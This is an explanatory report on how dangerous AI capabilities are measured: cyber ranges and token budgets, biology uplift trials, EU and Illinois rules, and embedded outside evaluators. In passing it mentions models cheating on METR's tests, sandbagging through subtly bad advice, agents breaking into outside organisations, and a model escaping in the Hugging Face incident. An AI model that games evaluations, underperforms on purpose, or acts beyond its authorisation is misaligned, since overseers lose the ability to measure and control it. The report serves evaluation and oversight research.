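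Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at 74% and 72%, so the gap between them and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance.

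These results are very hard to explain by memorisation, because AISI never wrote a solution that could have leaked, and the models had no internet access. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

However, AISI had misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access than it intended, although they still had no login credentials. Using an unintended opening is part of the skill in a hacking test, but because of the extra access, the runs are good evidence of what the models can do from inside a network and weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

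Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the completion rate doesn't distinguish them, but time and cost do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

### How the computing budget changes the score

Given those medians, a tester could easily have reported a failure by setting a token or time limit that sounded generous, without changing the model or its instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, which AISI has used for its puzzles, would have stopped at least six of the 12 successful runs. A limit of 24 hours would have stopped at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11.

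AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range on a budget below 30 million. A tester who split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would therefore have recorded ten failures.

Success rates on the puzzles also rise with the token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Gaining another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. In AISI's actual tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

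AISI converts its puzzle results into time horizons, as METR does, but at 80% reliability.

| Tokens per task | Best current models | One recent model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | about 4 hours |

If a policy required safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours, the best models would be far below the threshold with the small budget and well above it with the large one. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

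A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that an hour-long task takes a model millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a tester who keeps the old limit to make results comparable will also underestimate progress.

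*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total token budget, counting the ten as a success if any was right. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on a difficult exam covering many subjects, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on practical command-line tasks, where one of the newest models did worse. The comparison didn't include hacking tasks, but the 30-million-token minimum on The Last Ones suggests that the budget for a complete attack should go first to making runs long enough, and then to repeating them.

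### When has a tester spent enough?

A tester can check whether a larger budget would still help by looking at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope there as

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at half the budget and 42% at the full budget, the slope is about 6.6 points. They treat anything below 1 point as levelling off.

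By that standard, all ten models examined on AISI's puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. The standard sets a high bar for saying a model has levelled off. With 71 puzzles and five attempts at each, two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as improvement. This is a sensible way to err in a danger test, because the tester will call a score a lower bound when in doubt. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one.

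Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone who wants value for money. A government or a criminal group with one valuable target might pay far more, so a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability should use a larger budget than that.

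Cost is a weak reason to stop testing early on a range. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, while AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The time the runs take is harder to avoid, though a tester can run several copies of the range at once.

A reader can interpret a low score only if the report gives the token, time and spending limits for each run, the number of runs, and how many hit a limit before the model stopped on its own. The report should give the score at several budgets and show whether, and how fast, it was still rising at the largest one. It should also describe the tools, how the software condensed earlier work to fit the model's memory, and whether the model found out that an attempt had failed. It should name the exact model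 version, because Mythos Preview's results changed within weeks under the same name.

### Defenders and safeguards

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can make repeated mistakes and still finish. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing a model and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, even a model that never failed a step would finish only 3.4% of its runs. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

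Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but still no person or AI system responding to alarms. It is also small, has no real users and, unlike most organisations, doesn't use cloud services. AISI had to turn off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

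Other researchers have begun to test models against defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that models could get past some protections on individual machines but left warning signals, and that their results varied greatly from run to run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders. Such tests would be more realistic, but their results would be harder to compare because they would depend on the defender's skill. A developer could also lower its model's score by choosing a strong defender. Running the same model with and without defenders would separate its ability from the effect of the defence.

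For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests, so the results don't show what an ordinary user can do with the public versions. With safeguards on, a long chain of steps could make a highly capable model appear almost harmless, because a filter that blocked one step in ten at random would have the same effect as the defender in the example.

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, more tokens or human guidance might improve them. This is right about what the models can do in that range, but the results could overstate their chance of success against a defended company.

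### Unknown flaws in real software

A model can also prove its ability outside a simulation by finding a previously unreported flaw in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model found and exploited several such flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Memory can't explain these findings, and it can't explain the two undisclosed flaws that Astra found in OpenAI's own test. If the software's maintainers confirm and repair a flaw, the evidence comes from people who gain nothing from the model's score. To fake this evidence, a developer would have to get human researchers to find a valuable flaw and then credit the model with the discovery.

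Confirming the flaws takes time, however. Irregular is reporting them privately and withholding the details because some may still exist in systems people use. Outsiders have to rely on Irregular's account until the maintainers confirm the flaws, and a developer may have to decide on a release before then.

Nobody can calculate a success rate for finding unknown flaws, either, because nobody knows how many there are to find. In a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software, and the seven finalist teams' AI systems found 54 of them, or 77%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The teams also found 18 previously unknown flaws, which can't be expressed as a percentage in the same way.

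As in red-teaming, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. A developer that wanted a low score could search well-examined software for a day and truthfully report no discoveries.

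## Controlled trials of what people can do with a model

A cyber range tests what a model can do by itself, but much of the worry about biology concerns a person who does the physical work with a model's help. An uplift trial directly measures how much the model helps that person. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task, and compare how many succeed.

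People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better educated than people who don't. Random assignment spreads these differences across both groups, so a large gap in the results is probably due to the model.

### What can still bias a trial

A laboratory trial might measure success by using a machine to count the living cells in a participant's flask. The model's advice raises that score only if it helps someone produce the cells, so guessing among answer choices or memorising an exam doesn't help.

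The rest of the trial is easier to influence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from fields such as medicine and psychology. It lists several sources of bias, including control participants who secretly use AI, model updates during the study, unrepresentative participants and outcomes that are too narrow. Secret use shrinks the measured difference between the groups, by about a tenth if a tenth of the control group used the model as fully as the other group did.

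A developer that wanted to find no uplift could choose a task that almost nobody can finish, or one that almost everybody can, because either leaves little room for a model to make a difference. It could also recruit people who rarely use AI, give them no training, leave the model's refusals on, or test last year's model. These choices are all easy to make, and each has an innocent explanation.

A sandbagging model could also lower the result by giving subtly bad advice, but the advice would have less effect if participants could compare answers from several developers' models.

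### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The control group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

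All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. They then got goals but no instructions, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, and participants never joined the tasks into one complete process, although they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a harmless virus.

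The researchers also took precautions against bias. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, at a time registered in advance, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups until they got a split they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and the analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group.

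After the study, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They still didn't know who had used models, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table adds the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

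| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger (80% succeeded with models and 63% without) and statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and testing more tasks makes it more likely that one will show such a gap by chance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

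Hong and colleagues then split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At all but one of these steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people again.

After seeing the results, they also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It estimates that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the analysis treats the tasks as related and the better results on the other tasks raise it. That is reasonable if a model that helps with one task tends to help with the others, but the models in this trial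 may have been more useful for some tasks than others, since they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but did provide a modest benefit. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people in each group. The actual rates were far lower, and a small difference between two low rates is much harder to detect.

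Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without a model and that a model doubles this to 13.2%. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The bracketed sum is 0.0616 + 0.1146, or 0.176, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.00436. The trial would therefore need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The table shows the same calculation for other effect sizes.

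| Success rate with a model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (1.4 times) | 1,640 | 2,710 |
| 13.2% (twice) | 320 | 530 |
| 19.8% (three times) | 100 | 160 |
| 33% (five times) | 32 | 53 |

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, so it would miss such an effect almost two times in three. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling.

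A finding of "no significant difference" can't by itself rule out a dangerous effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with a model to the rate without one runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making novices much less likely to complete the core sequence, or more than twice as likely. If 1,000 novices tried it, 66 would succeed without a model at the control group's rate, and about 173 would succeed with one at the top of the interval.

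The interval does rule out a fivefold effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would matter, and claiming safety only if the data exclude an effect of that size. By this standard, the laboratory trial supports a claim that uplift on the core sequence was less than threefold, but not that it was less than twofold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough to meet that target for a fivefold increase, but too small if the smallest effect of concern is a doubling of the number of capable people.

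A developer could easily exploit low statistical power by running a small trial and truthfully reporting that it found no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues list one earlier trial with only eight people in each group. In a pass-or-fail trial of that size, if nobody succeeded without the model, at least five of the eight people with it would have to succeed for a standard two-sided test to give a significant result. If the true success rates were 6.6% without the model and 33% with it, such a trial would detect this fivefold uplift only about 6% of the time.

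A stricter significance level reduces false discoveries, but in a danger test with a fixed number of participants, it also makes a real effect easier to miss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of participants needed to detect a doubling to about 540 per group. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and I think they are right for release decisions.

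### Trials on paper and on computers

Earlier trials mostly asked participants for plans or answers. In RAND's 2024 study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, with four to six teams in each condition. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, plans made with a model scored 0.94 times as high as plans made without one, which was not a significant difference. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also tested much weaker models than today's, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

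The same review shows how much the results of small trials can vary. Anthropic twice had people use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The ratio was 2.1 in one trial, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 in the other, which was not.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered exam questions, alternating between having a model and not having one. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, each either with models throughout or without them.

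In Zhang and colleagues' study, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. They write that novices became 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the secret exam about failed experiments, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

The study has weaknesses. The ten people who answered the exam questions took turns in a fixed rather than random order, and their results may not hold for other novices. Some participants also found questions from two public exams online. Still, the effect is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets.

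### Why practical work showed less uplift

Both groups of researchers used models from mid-2025, so better models don't explain the gap between exam questions and laboratory work. Chance doesn't fully explain it either, because the 5.4-fold gain on the virology exam is more than twice the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62.

On an exam, participants only have to submit an answer, so they can copy the model's. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. An uplift trial based on such questions is therefore close to an ordinary exam for the model, with a person passing on some of the answers, and has the same weaknesses. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues'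 trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The choice of questions also makes the gain look larger. SecureBio had removed virology questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so a control group with only the internet was bound to do badly. Zhang and colleagues' one exception, a long virology task, supports this explanation. Both groups received a scientific paper containing much of what they needed, and the control group scored 58.2% against 53.4% for the group with models.

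A single bad answer can also ruin practical work, because failing one step of the core sequence fails the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues found that people with models asked sooner than the control group for materials to assemble DNA, but got the right materials at about the same rate. Novices often can't spot mistakes by the models that a specialist might have noticed.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, for instance, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more did no better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

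The result surprised most experts. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, predicting 30% and 40%.

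### Uplift as the main measure of safety

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that harmful uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. They define it as

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

U is 27.7/5.1, or 5.4, for the virology exam and 0.79 for the core laboratory sequence. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

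A ratio is easy to compare across tasks but unreliable when few people succeed unaided. If one fewer person in the control group had completed the core sequence, U would have been 0.99 instead of 0.79, and with two fewer it would have been 1.32. The ratio also does not show how many people gain the ability. A fivefold rise from 0.1% to 0.5% adds four capable people per thousand, while a threefold rise from 20% to 60% adds 400.

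Developers could also lower U by making the control group stronger, for example by recruiting people with some laboratory training. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing the success rates themselves, which makes this easier to spot. They also want a third condition in which the model works alone, to distinguish people who use its help well from people who merely pass on its answers.

### Cost, delay and stand-in tasks

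The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, in a post for METR (2026). He thinks the need for skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money, since good biology exams are also expensive to write. But a trial with 320 people in each group, each working the same number of hours, would need about 100,000 participant-hours in the laboratory.

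Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their results six months after it ended. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards later, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

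Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using data from earlier trials. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a limit. This would be faster, but a developer could avoid a trial by lowering the benchmark scores, which may be much easier than reducing what people can do with the model. There are also few good trials to base the predictions on, and in the largest one, exam scores were a poor guide to practical success.

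Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, which limits what a trial can test. The harmless tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An ethics board approved the trial, safety officers watched the participants, and outside advisers considered whether publication was safe.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well performance on a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks. In their main proposal, performance on the stand-in should explain at least a quarter of the variation, but in their worked example they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Both standards allow most of the variation to go unexplained, and nobody can ethically run the final check of comparing the stand-in with a real attack.

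For now, linking trial results to real risk depends on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, including accidents. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial were to find 25% of participants completing the core tasks with models and 5% without. These are only opinions, but recording them before the next trial makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

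A trial with novices also doesn't test what a model adds to a skilled team, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. In its post, METR calls for trials with experts but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and original research has no established protocol to judge success against.

### When the model doesn't need the person

An uplift trial with two groups measures what people achieve, so it can underestimate a model that does better working alone. A novice could hand the whole task to the model, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would often have worked better on their exams. In hacking, the Astra models solved Zero Energy with no human help, but they might have looked less capable in a trial where novices had to approve every command.

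Vaccaro and colleagues' third condition would reveal this on a computer-based task, but the ratio U omits that condition, so a developer that reported only U could miss the more dangerous way of using its model. Biology still depends on physical work, so novices' mistakes strongly affect the result. Hong and colleagues warn that tools that automate laboratory work could change this. A trial of such a system would have to let the model run the equipment itself, as well as advise a novice at the bench.

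## Rules on who tests and how hard

A laboratory trial with too few people, a cyber range with a low token limit and a red team that has only a week can all make a model look safer than it is. The developer usually chooses those limits, and it gains from a low danger score. Competition adds to the pressure. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, sees a clear danger that some companies will release products they haven't tested enough, according to cash.ch's Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

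Outsiders can rarely prove afterwards that a developer tested too little. Transcripts often show how a model cheated, but they don't cover attempts that nobody ran. If a tester sets a low token limit, the records show only genuine failures, not what the model would have done with more tokens. Some rules therefore specify how hard developers should test, and others bring in people who have less to gain from a low score.

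### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers capability testing and, according to the European Commission, concerns only a small number of providers. These providers may comply by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

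Under the chapter, elicitation should be at least state of the art and should keep the risk of under-elicitation low, for instance through more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning. A developer that tried one plain prompt on a small token budget would clearly not meet this standard. But the chapter sets no budget, so a developer that stops while the score is still rising can argue that other developers stop there too.

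Testers must also at least match the people who could realistically misuse the model, and give it the tools its users will have. These rules make it hard to justify reporting only the lower of two scores when users can get the higher one, as they could with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. However, the developer decides who counts as a realistic attacker, so OpenAI and Meta could each say they had matched one, even though they tested differently. OpenAI assumed a well-funded expert and retrained gpt-oss, while Meta assumed attackers without such expertise and didn't retrain CWM.

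The chapter requires testers to guard against sandbagging, so a developer that follows it can't simply accept a surprisingly low score. But it doesn't give them a method that works. Fine-tuning on correct answers does well on short tasks with an answer key but is much less proven on long projects.

Developers must also have independent outsiders test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for developers that can't appoint a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. That similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a low score can help exempt a model from the outside testing that might have shown that the score was too low. The developer also appoints the evaluator, so it can choose an inexperienced one.

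Developers describe their tests in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This makes it risky to misdescribe a test, but samples can't show that a developer skipped a test, and five samples reveal little by themselves. For example, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and five random transcripts of those runs would have included at least one of the 14 only about 17% of the time.

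### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. A recall would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

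The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including independent outside testing. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

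In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests from the EU AI Office. The requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

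By early December 2026, publicly known enforcement had gone no further than these requests. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, according to Mondaq. Such an evaluation would be a much stronger check on under-elicitation, because an official tester gains nothing by stopping early.

It is also unclear how early in a model's development the rules apply. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Under either reading, the rules might not cover models that a company uses internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for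 meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### Annual audits in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

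DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law's phrase "independent audit of compliance". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The audit should catch a developer that promises to give its model ten attempts at each task but gives it only three. If the framework promised only three, the developer would probably pass, even if the model did much better with ten.

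The whistleblowing rules may do more to address under-elicitation, because the employees who ran the tests know what they left out. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update employees who use it every month, and give directors quarterly summaries.

The penalties are small compared with the EU's. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The EU's maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

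### What METR could publish about Sol

A developer that hires an outside tester can still restrict what the tester sees and publishes. METR described its terms in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated too much for METR to measure its time horizon reliably. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and not interfere with METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

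The arrangement was still useful. METR used its own tasks and scoring rules, and it published three results where a developer might have preferred one. It also saw the model's unedited reasoning and tested a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

Readers couldn't count on hearing about a bad result. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 evaluations on such terms, 20 of them find a serious problem, and developers block half of those 20. Readers then see 90 reports, 10 of them alarming, and put the rate of serious problems at 11% instead of 20%. METR gives no sign that OpenAI blocked anything, but readers need to know that a developer could. If evaluators are allowed to say when a developer has removed something important, readers can at least tell which conclusions rest on evidence they haven't seen.

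### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR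 agrees with the removal.

So far METR is the only evaluator with these rights. SecureBio, which runs many of the private biology tests, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels and needs the company's permission to publish. The right to publish independently therefore remains weak for biology tests.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

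On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week project starting in early December and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

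According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can use | Limits on publishing |
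|---|---|---|
| METR testing Sol | The model and its unedited reasoning | OpenAI approves the text |
| METR inside Anthropic | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic may remove limited kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and test results | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts | As for Apollo, and no results on internal-only models |

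Critics also object to the evaluators' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Evaluators could therefore miss a cause of under-elicitation, since a decision to drop an expensive test might appear only in those messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

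OpenAI's first assessments mostly examine how models behave and whether the company's safeguards and monitoring work. They don't directly check whether OpenAI tried hard enough when it measured dangerous capabilities, so it could still get a lower score by trying less hard.

### What deep access can add

An earlier METR assessment of Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows how access to internal evidence can change the reading of a published number. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of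 the indicators.

The public statement may well have been true, but "about 2" would have been more informative than "not yet 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public document would have had much less reason to think so.

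METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't check the reasoning.

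### Secrecy, cost and the next invitation

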